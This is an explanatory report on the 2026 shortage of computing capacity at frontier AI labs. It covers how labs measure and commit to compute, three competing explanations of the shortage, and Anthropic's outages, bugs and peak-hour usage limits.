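# The 2026 shortage of computing capacity at frontier AI labs: how firms changed their plans and what it implies for scaling and competition

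## Computing capacity and how AI labs buy it

Computing capacity, or compute, is the stock of AI chips a company can use to develop AI models, run them for customers and do research. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, need enormous amounts of it. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other large ones are Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In 2026 several of these firms wanted more compute than they could get in time at the prices they had planned on, and the press began to write about a compute shortage, or compute crunch. By December investors were worried instead that the labs' revenue would not grow fast enough to pay for all the capacity on order.

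### What the chips do

A language model is a very long list of numbers, and a computer produces an answer by doing multiplications and additions with them. AI chips do many thousands of these operations at once, while ordinary processors do a few at a time. Nvidia sells the most common kind of AI chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU). Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often a little shorter than a word, and the computer has to go through the numbers again for each token the model writes.

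Training compute is the capacity used to produce a model. The chips run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust its numbers until its predictions improve. *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, a spring 2026 article in Scientific American, reports that this can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months. Inference compute runs the finished model, for customers or for the lab's own staff. Research compute covers all the work before the final training run, such as small trial models and tests of new methods.

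The final training run is a fairly small part of an AI lab's spending on compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half for research and development (including training) and half for inference. The share for research and development was larger in 2024. For that year, Epoch AI also compared the estimated cost of the final training runs of OpenAI's released models with the company's whole cloud bill, and concluded that most of the research and development compute had gone into experiments.

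Anthropic spends a larger share on research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to the prospectus for its stock listing (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Research and development therefore made up roughly 80% of the $12.1 billion total. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini 2026) cites the same prospectus for a total compute cost of $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Two quarters at that rate would come to only $11.2 billion, so the research figure probably includes some things besides chips.

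A lab can move most chips from one use to another, so its teams constantly negotiate over how to divide them. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, discussed this in a May 13 podcast interview, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026). According to the machine transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. Rao added that the compute Anthropic's own employees use could bring in billions of dollars of revenue if the company sold it instead. So when a lab says it is short of compute, it has already set aside what it wants for itself.

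### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Companies usually state their computing capacity in gigawatts (GW), the electric power their data centers can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The unit is convenient because data center developers have to arrange power first, and because people can use it without knowing which chips are inside. But it is an imprecise measure of computing, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

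The other common measure, the H100-equivalent, compares a chip's computing speed with that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines it as the chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's later GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents per GPU. Real performance can differ because peak speed leaves out factors such as how fast a chip can fetch data from memory.

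OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have published its power capacity over several years. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). To convert these figures into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. It then divides the added power by what each type of chip draws once installed in a server, and multiplies by that chip's speed relative to an H100. The last column below shows the power divided by the number of H100-equivalents.

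| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kW |

Over the two years, OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold and its computing capacity about 17-fold. On average, power roughly tripled each year and computing capacity roughly quadrupled, so anyone who tracks only gigawatts will underestimate the growth in computing capacity.

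The reason is the turnover of chips. An installed H100 draws about 1.45 kW. An installed GB200 draws 2.09 kW but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, or 0.83 kW for each. The 2023 fleet still held many A100s, which are older and less efficient, so it averaged more than 1.45 kW per H100-equivalent. In 2025 OpenAI added 1.3 GW and about 1.36 million H100-equivalents, or 0.96 kW for each, as expected if most of the new capacity was GB200s and related chips.

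These estimates have wide margins. Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million units. It also allows a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling and other overhead, which would mean fewer chips. Epoch AI checked its estimates against a second set based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the going price of a chip-hour. The two methods roughly agree for 2025, at 1.64 million and 1.74 million units, but for 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000. If the higher 2024 figure is right, OpenAI's compute grew only about 3.2-fold in 2025, hardly faster than its power. The quadrupling of compute is therefore less certain than the tripling of power. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power directly, and the error ranges of the two methods overlap.

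Comparing companies by gigawatts can also mislead. Epoch AI thinks that about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power, was Amazon's Trainium2 chip, which provides roughly 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The mix of Nvidia chips in its model of OpenAI provides about 945. A gigawatt at Anthropic therefore provided perhaps a fifth less computing capacity than a gigawatt at OpenAI, depending on the data center.

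### Buying ahead of demand

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, mainly the largest ones, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). DeepMind and Meta's AI lab instead use chips from their parent companies, which also have other uses for them. Friar described OpenAI's approach, which keeps debt and construction off the company's books, as "partnering rather than owning".

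To supply capacity at this scale, someone has to find a site, secure power, order chips and put up a building, and few suppliers will do that until a customer has promised to pay. The lab therefore signs a compute commitment, a contract to pay for capacity over several years, usually before that capacity exists. Axios reported in *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) that Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 GW of capacity from Amazon. Forlini found contracts in Anthropic's prospectus lasting from one to twenty years.

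The lab must therefore guess its demand a year or two in advance, which is very hard at the rates these companies are growing. Rao speaks of a "cone of uncertainty", in which small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. For example, Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year, or about 21% a month. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply demand by 100, compared with 29 at 15% a month. A lab that bought capacity for the faster rate but grew at the slower one would have more than three times the capacity it could sell.

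"If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," Rao said in the May interview. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given an example in February, which Fortune (2026) reported. If revenue of around $10 billion grew tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in two years, about the time it takes to build and reserve a data center. In theory, Anthropic could commit to spending a similar sum on compute. But if revenue then reached only $800 billion, the company would still owe the full trillion and could not avoid bankruptcy. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows why a fast-growing lab will order less compute than its growth trend suggests, and so will run short whenever the trend holds.

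Anthropic's prospectus provides a real example of the problem. According to Kahn, the company has committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and it must pay much of that regardless of how much its customers use. (Other counts of its total commitments are higher, depending on what they include, and reach roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.) But about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by consumption, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June 2026, its customers had contractually committed to about $10.8 billion in future revenue.

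A lab that buys too little compute has to turn customers away or give them worse service, and a rival with spare chips can take them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* noted that when Anthropic capped use at peak hours in spring 2026, OpenAI said it would double its limits. A lab with too little compute may also fall behind in research, which Rao treats as part of the same mistake. Friar argues that OpenAI would have grown faster with more chips. Her evidence is that its annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion over the same years in which its power rose from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 GW. The two rose closely together, but that doesn't show which caused the other, because a company whose sales triple will also rent three times the compute.

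Labs have some ways to ease this dilemma. OpenAI says it commits money in stages as demand appears and writes flexibility into its contracts. Anthropic has spent years making its software run on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips so that it can use whatever capacity is available. A source told Axios that Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours. A lab with more chips than its customers need can give the surplus to its researchers, but research brings in no revenue to pay for them.

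### Why flat subscriptions lead to usage limits

A lab that underestimates demand has to divide a fixed number of chips among its customers, which makes the way it charges them very important. Businesses and developers mostly pay per token, so heavier users pay more, while consumers mostly pay a flat fee, often $20 a month.

Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, explained to Scientific American why a flat fee works badly for AI. Most internet services can offer unlimited use because an extra hour of use costs them almost nothing. Someone who uses Google's office software all day costs Google little more than someone who opens it once a week. With AI, a person who uses the model ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much.

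Suppose a typical subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $8 of compute. A subscriber who uses ten times as much costs the lab $80 and still pays $20, so the lab loses $60, which is its margin on five typical subscribers. The flat fee also gives heavy users no reason to limit their use. Software agents make this worse because they can send requests all day without their owner's attention.

When chips are short, serving one subscriber not only costs the lab money but also leaves less capacity for others. Demand also peaks when people are awake and working, while the lab pays for its chips around the clock. A lab may therefore set a usage limit, a cap on how much a customer can use in a given period, and tighten it at busy times. It can also send easy questions to a smaller, cheaper model, as ChatGPT does by default, or raise the price. Heim expects that prices will eventually keep demand within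 capacity, but thought that in spring 2026 the labs still preferred limits so that everybody could keep using the product.

A usage limit alone is weak evidence of a shortage, because a lab with plenty of chips would still want to cap a subscriber who costs it four times the subscription fee. A limit is better evidence if it suddenly tightens at peak hours for customers whose usage the lab accepted a month earlier.

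### The course of 2026

In January, Friar called compute "the scarcest resource in AI." The shortage became public in late March, when heavy users of Claude were using up their five-hour allowance in as little as 20 minutes. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, that spring. At the end of April, it wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it was bringing capacity online faster to get ahead of shortages. In May, Anthropic arranged to rent an entire data center from a competitor, Musk's xAI. By then, the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

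Doubts about demand emerged in the autumn. AI stocks fell on October 8 after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Later that month Anthropic published its prospectus. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which was slow for the company. Investors were still willing to put $81 billion into its stock listing in November.

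OpenAI ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). When the news came out on December 4, Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% and other chipmakers' shares also fell. *“钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, attributed the fall partly to fears that slower growth at the labs would reduce chip orders. A harsh Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive also weighed on the market.

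## Three views of the 2026 shortage

Observers hold three main views of the shortage. The hardware view is that chips, memory and electricity will stay scarce for years because demand is growing faster than anyone can add capacity. The forecasting view is that labs and suppliers misjudged demand, and that the same kind of mistake could soon leave them with too many chips. The capital view is that the industry will run out of money before it runs out of hardware. The views overlap, and some people, most visibly OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have argued for more than one.

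### Hardware stays scarce

In April 2026 Sarah Friar told the Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time looking for capacity OpenAI could use soon, and that the company had to decide which projects to shelve for lack of it. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which summarized the Journal's report, also cited a Bank of America forecast that demand would exceed supply through at least 2029. It gives no figures behind the forecast, but people who hold the hardware view offer several reasons to expect a long shortage.

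Demand is growing very fast, mainly because software agents use far more tokens than people who chat with a model. In an October meeting with Samsung executives, Altman said the top user consumed about 100,000 tokens a month in early 2020 and 100 billion in early 2026, a million times as many. We can't infer much about typical users from the heaviest one, but Altman's point was that a single person's use has no obvious ceiling. In September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, chip industry sources said demand for AI infrastructure would probably keep rising anyway (Liu, 2026, *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*).

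The labs can also afford to pay more. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made this argument in an August podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dylan Patel* (2026). He estimates that a megawatt of compute costs a lab $10 million to $15 million, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. Even at $15 million, the price could more than triple before it exceeded that revenue. Such a lab will keep buying as prices rise, and can outbid companies that earn less from the same chips.

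However, Patel's comparison seems to cover only the compute that serves customers, which made up about a fifth of Anthropic's compute and research spending in the first half of 2026. Spread over all its compute, Anthropic's revenue comes to roughly $10 million per megawatt, about what the compute costs. So Anthropic can easily outbid others for chips to serve waiting customers, but it has much less room to pay more for research chips.

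Supply responds slowly. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told the Journal that hardware takes a long time to arrive, data centers take a long time to build, and other customers had already claimed the power available through 2026. Memory is also tight. Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Micron, another memory maker, had commitments for more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 shipments, and its managers could not see when supply and demand would balance.

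Together, these premises imply that a shortage can last even while supply grows very quickly. Suppose supply doubles every year and demand triples. After two years, a market that started in balance will have four times the supply but nine times the demand, so suppliers can meet less than half of the demand. In practice, prices would rise until some buyers gave up, and most of them would not be leading labs.

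Some people who expect a long shortage think electricity is the scarce item. The Next Web's *AI’s power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks*, citing Bloomberg, describes power as the binding constraint and chips as the earlier one. This matters for telling the views apart because, if power is the tightest limit, chip factories could catch up with their orders while labs were still short of compute. Chipmakers would then have a surplus, with finished chips waiting for buildings to put them in.

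Most people who describe a long shortage gain from it in some way. Cloud companies can charge more for scarce capacity, and a lab that is raising money wants investors to see customers waiting. Prices are harder to dismiss than these companies' statements. The Decoder reports that an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 on the spot market in April, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. Buyers would not have paid that if they could easily have found chips elsewhere. The two-month rise shows that chips were scarce in spring, but it is little help in judging a forecast that runs to 2029.

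### Bad forecasts turn a shortage into a surplus

On the forecasting view, Anthropic ran short in spring 2026 because its customers multiplied faster than it had planned for when it ordered compute, and other firms held some of the chips it could have used. xAI had a whole data center to spare, which Anthropic rented in May. David Hsu, the founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down. If the whole industry had run out of capacity, Retool would not have found a more reliable service elsewhere.

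Companies can also make the opposite error and overestimate demand. Altman described this on November 16, 2026, at an event held by the news outlet Semafor. He noted that many companies now make AI chips, and said many of them "think they're going to sell most of the volume to us and Anthropic" (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). But OpenAI has "some limited amount of demand," and he said the chipmakers are all talking to their suppliers, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips."

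The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) gave a fuller version of the explanation. For a long time Nvidia was the industry's only major chip supplier, so anyone planning how many silicon wafers to make could ask a company like OpenAI what it would need and get a usable answer. Now AMD, Google, Cerebras and others compete with Nvidia, and each may count the same future order as its own.

Double counting can worsen a shortage and later cause a surplus, which could be expensive. Suppose the big labs will need 10 million chips in 2028, and three chipmakers each expect to sell them 6 million. Together the chipmakers reserve factory time and memory for 18 million chips, 8 million more than the labs will buy. Until the chips arrive, the excess orders make factory time and memory look scarcer than they are. Once the chips arrive, the chipmakers have 8 million they can't sell.

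This makes full order books weak evidence for the hardware view. Duprey collected several suppliers' statements about demand. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said demand was higher than supply. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centers, said customers had reserved nearly all its output for 2027 and had begun reserving output for 2028. A long-lasting shortage would produce statements like these, but so would several suppliers counting the same orders. To tell the two apart, one would need to know which customers have paid deposits and which can still cancel.

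OpenAI encouraged suppliers to plan for very large orders. In October 2025 it signed a letter of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, DIGITIMES reported. A letter of intent usually leaves binding terms for later, but a memory maker deciding whether to build a factory could hardly ignore one that size. In August 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that OpenAI had committed to use Nvidia equipment on a large scale through 2030. Duprey puts that commitment at about 12 GW, more than six times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

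The fear of overbuilding predates the shortage. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) reported a December 2025 warning from Howard Marks, a co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, that the construction boom could end in a glut, with some data centers uneconomic and some owners bankrupt. By autumn 2026 the fear was common among stock investors. The Information's *AI Stocks’ Big Worry* named a chip glut as their main concern, in a week when Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6% in one day. But share prices are a poor guide to investors' views on chip demand, because Huang had recently resigned over a scandal and rumors of his return were also moving Nvidia's shares.

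Altman's remark is limited evidence of a surplus. It was about chips, and in the same interview he described data center construction as solid. He may also have been bargaining, because OpenAI has its own chip and gains if suppliers believe it can do without them. He probably also overstated how few buyers matter. He told Samsung's executives that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving large increases in demand, but Dylan Patel estimates that the two labs account for about a third of the compute coming online in 2026. If Patel is right, the other two thirds is going to customers whose plans could soften a fall in the labs' orders or make it worse.

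### Money runs out first

The capital view starts from the cost of building. Huang estimated that a single gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The consulting firm McKinsey projects that the world could need 156 GW of data centers by 2030. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article published by The Information, combines the two figures into a total investment of nearly $7 trillion. (Building 156 GW from nothing at that price would cost $7.8 trillion, but some of it already exists.)

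The labs cannot pay such sums from revenue, so they or the companies that rent them computing capacity have to borrow. Lenders want to know who will still be paying rent in five years. Charles Fisher, the chief financial officer of the cloud company Lambda, who used to raise money for cable television networks, said in the article that lenders find AI data centers harder to judge than those networks. Cable lasts for decades, while accountants expect a GPU to last about six years. Lenders also worry that a few customers account for most of the demand.

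A contract with a financially strong tenant removes much of the worry. *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* (Hoffman, 2026) argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked that strength, because they needed to borrow a lot but had neither profits nor a credit record. Chip companies therefore guaranteed some of the labs' obligations. But if a chip company guarantees too much, lenders will start to doubt that company too. On the capital view, the buildout will stop growing at that point even if customers are still waiting and factories could deliver more chips.

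SiliconANGLE's *The third leg of AI's infrastructure race isn't silicon or power* (2026) proposed this explanation in April, when chip prices were climbing and well before the bad news of the autumn. In October, Hoffman called money the AI boom's next bottleneck and wrote that lenders had become noticeably more fearful and exasperated (*The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, 2026).

The sponsored article is weaker support than its title suggests. It reports on a panel of executives from Lambda, Nebius and CoreWeave, three cloud companies that rent out AI chips, and the panelists did not quite agree with the headline. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave thought that capital markets would always have money for contracts with creditworthy customers. Fisher said that the difficulty "can be less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because a data center takes years to build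 while customers arrive much faster. All three companies depend on lenders and have reason to sound reassuring. Their remarks still support the narrower claim that money is plentiful for borrowers with strong contracts and scarce for everyone else.

Altman rejected the capital view outright in November. When the interviewer asked if Anthropic's stock listing would leave too little money for OpenAI, he said the past year had seen "way too much investor demand and not enough supply" (Constantin, 2026, *'Heroes have flaws'*). Anthropic's successful listing supports his claim about shareholders, but Hoffman was writing about lenders. A shareholder may accept a large risk of loss for a small chance of an enormous gain, while a lender can at best get the loan back with interest. Shareholders could therefore stay enthusiastic for some time after lenders became nervous.

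Money and chips cannot remove every obstacle to expansion. The Next Web's *Nvidia stopped funding the AI boom alone* reports that 500 US towns have banned data centers, so even a builder with full funding and enough GPUs would have to build elsewhere.

### OpenAI in April and November

In April, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company could not find enough compute. In November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that suppliers were planning to sell it too much. The two statements are compatible, although many readers took the second as a reversal. Friar was describing chips that OpenAI could use within months, while Altman was describing many suppliers' combined plans for later years.

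Altman also made both points in a single meeting on October 31, when he answered questions from about 50 presidents of Samsung companies at a training center south of Seoul. 박 and 임 (2026) describe the exchange in *'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼… "장기적으론 수요 폭발"*, using a record that their newspaper, Financial News, obtained. Asked whether demand for AI, memory and data centers could level off over the next five to ten years, Altman said that it would have ups and downs in the short term, that some of it had been double counted, and that a supply shock and an unsettled period might come. Asked about the biggest bottleneck, he listed four (the supply chain, funding, safety and public acceptance, and the pace at which businesses change) and named chip supply and data centers as the largest limit for the next few years. He asked for more investment in the supply chain.

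These answers are consistent if Altman expects a long shortage that eases for a time, or a shortage of memory and buildings alongside a surplus of processors. He did not say which. In *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, Jie (2026) saw two problems behind the trip to Korea, securing enough memory and raising billions of dollars, so OpenAI seems to have been constrained by both hardware and money at the same time.

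Altman's emphasis changed during the year, though. In an interview published by Colossus, he discussed a plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week. That would be 52 GW a year, about 27 times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A supplier who heard that plan would not have expected OpenAI's demand to be "limited". OpenAI's sales may partly explain the change. Its revenue was flat between the end of September and the end of November, the period in which Altman gave both of his warnings. He did not offer this explanation himself, and he continued to describe demand for AI as strong.

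### What each view predicts

The views part on four questions of fact:

- Did firms ration services and drop projects because they lacked compute, or for other reasons?
- Is demand still growing faster than the capacity to serve it?
- What limits new supply, and how long would that limit take to lift?
- Will lenders and shareholders keep paying until the revenue arrives?

The answers affect how much scaling slows and which companies gain from the shortage. The views also imply different prices, usage limits and contracts, which outsiders can observe.

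| | Hardware view | Forecasting view | Capital view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of renting chips | Stays high or rises, for older chips too | Falls when large deliveries arrive | Stays high, because builders add little capacity |
| Orders for new chips | Keep growing | Fall as buyers cancel duplicate orders | Fall as builders fail to get loans |
| Usage limits | Ease briefly, then tighten as demand catches up | Ease and stay loose | Ease for customers who pay their full cost, and stay tight for flat-fee users |
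| Contracts | Longer, with payment in advance | Shorter, with more renegotiation and subletting | Available mainly to tenants with strong credit or a guarantor |

The first two rows are most useful together. If rents and chip orders both stay high, hardware is probably the limit. If both fall, suppliers probably built for demand that did not exist. High rents with falling orders would mean that customers still want compute but builders cannot pay for it. In a severe downturn, however, lenders might pull back because the labs have stopped paying their rent. Rents would then fall too, and the forecasting and capital views would predict much the same thing.

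Contract terms are harder to interpret because they fit more than one explanation. In late 2025, CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers who had previously signed for one year. A company with scarce chips can insist on such terms, as the hardware view predicts. But a company might also want long contracts because it expects prices to fall or needs the contracts to get loans. Despite strong demand, CoreWeave went on to lose $709 million in a single quarter, as Duprey notes.

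### Testing whether a shortage caused a change of plan

In 2026, almost any disappointing decision by an AI company could plausibly be blamed on the compute shortage. Companies had some reason to encourage this explanation, because excess demand looks better than an unprofitable product. Four questions help to identify which decisions the shortage actually caused.

The first consideration is whether the firm cited compute as a reason when it changed its plans. A statement made months later, when talk of a shortage was common, is weaker evidence. So is a vague mention of "heavy usage", which may mean only that some subscribers cost the firm more than they pay.

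A firm that is short of chips does not normally leave them idle, so the next question is whether the firm said it moved the capacity to another use. If it closed one product and gave the chips to another, it had to choose between them, as firms must in a shortage. But a firm with plenty of chips might also close a product that was losing money.

The strongest of the four signs is whether limits eased when new capacity arrived, because a firm has little control over when a data center opens. If a lab doubles its limits within days of getting more chips, a lack of chips was probably keeping them low. But limits can also ease because a rival has raised its own, or because a new model is cheaper to run.

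Finally, weak demand, cost or safety may explain the change as well as a shortage does. A lab may cancel a data center because it expects fewer customers, cap a subscription because it loses money, or hold back a model because it failed a safety test. When such an explanation fits equally well, one can conclude only that a shortage may have contributed.

OpenAI declined to expand its use of the data center in Abilene, Texas, the first in its Stargate project. Oracle, its partner, planned to expand the site for a different AI customer and then dropped that plan too. Many people in the industry wondered if demand was cooling, but Gardizy, who covers data centers for The Information, judged that it was not. OpenAI's decision gives little support to the hardware view, because a firm that turns down capacity is not obviously short of it. But the decision does not establish weak demand either,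 since OpenAI might have preferred another site, a lower price or newer chips.

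## What Anthropic changed when demand outran its capacity

Anthropic's compute shortage in the spring of 2026 is the best documented of any lab's. Customers bought far more than the company had planned for, and its service often failed. It began rationing capacity while it looked for more.

### Growth ahead of plan

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It rose to $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in early April, according to VentureBeat. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, an agent that reads a company's software, plans changes and carries them out. Developers who use Claude Code average 20 hours a week with it. Between February and early May, the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic doubled to over 1,000.

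Amodei explained the problem at a developer conference on May 6, saying Anthropic had planned for "a world of 10x growth per year" but "saw 80x". The 80x is an annualized rate, meaning revenue and usage would grow 80-fold in a year if they kept up the first quarter's pace. Revenue roughly tripled that quarter, and four triplings multiply it by 81. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) correctly reports the figure as annualized, but the article's title is wrong. If revenue had grown 80-fold in one quarter, it would have gone from $9 billion to $720 billion.

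Anthropic's plan also missed by less than "10x" and "80x" suggest, because both figures compound growth over a full year. Tenfold growth in a year is 1.78-fold growth in a quarter. The table compares Anthropic's revenue with steady tenfold annual growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The later rows annualize revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $16.8 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure comes from Mowshowitz.

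| Period | Annualized revenue | Tenfold path | Revenue relative to path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | $30 billion | $16 billion | 1.8 times |
| Second quarter | $46 billion | $21 billion | 2.2 times |
| Third quarter | $67 billion | $38 billion | 1.8 times |

On the tenfold path, Anthropic would have reached $30 billion in early July, so in April it was about three months ahead. That is a small error for a forecast of such fast growth, but a data center takes a year or two to build, so Anthropic could not simply get its chips three months early. The gap started to close in the third quarter, when revenue grew 45%, equivalent to about 4.4-fold growth in a year and well below the planned tenfold.

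Revenue is only a rough guide to how much compute customers need. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, while Kahn reports that the cost of serving tokens rose only 135%. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in almost $7, up from a little over $1. Anthropic may have served more tokens per chip, charged more for them or given more of its capacity to customers who paid well. OpenAI also argued that the $30 billion revenue figure was about $8 billion too high because of how Anthropic counted sales made through Amazon's and Google's clouds. If Anthropic counted those sales the same way in December and April, switching to OpenAI's method would change its growth rate little.

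Anthropic had accepted some risk of running short of compute. According to Axios, Amodei signaled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes an internal memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep." OpenAI was competing for the same customers, so it had reason to make the mistake sound serious.

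### Outages and software bugs

Anthropic's outages became frequent in mid-February. The Decoder reported that the Claude API, which businesses use to connect their own software to the model, was up 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to April 8. That is about 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud companies typically aim for 99.99%, which would allow 13 minutes over the same period. David Hsu, whose company Retool moved to OpenAI, complained that "Anthropic just goes down all the time."

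Some failures came when Claude was busiest. On Monday, March 16, free users of Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw a high rate of errors from about 7:00 to 9:35 a.m. Pacific time, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic described 5 to 11 a.m. on weekdays as its peak hours. Anthropic did not give a cause for the errors. A company short of chips might let service to free users suffer first, but an ordinary software fault could have produced the same errors.

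Software faults certainly caused some of the other trouble. For weeks, Claude Code users complained that it had become worse, and many suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving compute. Anthropic eventually traced the decline to three changes:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" so that answers would arrive sooner.
- On March 26, it released an update with a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning during a session.
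- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools, which made its code worse.

Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20 and reset every subscriber's usage limits three days later. The company says it never deliberately makes its models worse. It is still unclear whether the first change was meant to save compute, because a model that reasons less uses less compute whatever the motive.

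The March 26 bug used up subscribers' allowances faster than normal, and Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits the same day. The bug, and not only the shortage, may help explain why heavy users ran through a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes that week.

Anthropic attributed only some of the problems to bugs. In an April statement to Fortune, it said that "our infrastructure has been stretched", particularly at peak hours, and called compute a constraint across the industry.

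### Rationing in March and April

Anthropic first tried to encourage people to use Claude at quieter times. From March 13 to 28, it doubled the five-hour usage allowance outside weekday peak hours, and the extra use did not count toward weekly limits, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Anthropic called the promotion "a small thank you to everyone using Claude" in its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude's usage limits during off-peak hours* (2026).

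On March 26, two days before the offer ended, Anthropic tightened its limits during peak hours. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who works on Claude Code, announced the change on X and said it was "to manage growing demand for Claude". Free, Pro and Max users would use up their five-hour allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, but their weekly limits would stay the same. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reported that Shihipar expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. He advised people with large background jobs to run them at other times.

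These limits are good evidence that Anthropic was short of chips. If it had only wanted to lose less money on heavy subscribers, it could have cut their weekly limits. Anthropic pays for its chips around the clock, so moving a job from morning to night saves it little unless the chips are already fully used in the morning. At the time, Anthropic was probably much shorter of capacity during the peak window, which covers 30 of the 168 hours in a week, than during the rest of the week.

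The next restriction applied at all hours. On April 3, Anthropic announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw, which can clear a user's inbox or organize a calendar. Users could still run these tools on Claude if they paid for what they used, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

Engadget's *It's no longer free to use Claude through third-party tools like OpenClaw* quotes two reasons for the change from Boris Cherny of Anthropic. He wrote that capacity is "a resource we manage thoughtfully" and that Anthropic was putting customers of its own products and API first. He also said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The second reason would have applied even if Anthropic had plenty of chips. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage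 on Claude subscriptions* reports that someone with a $20 subscription could use OpenClaw to run agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API.

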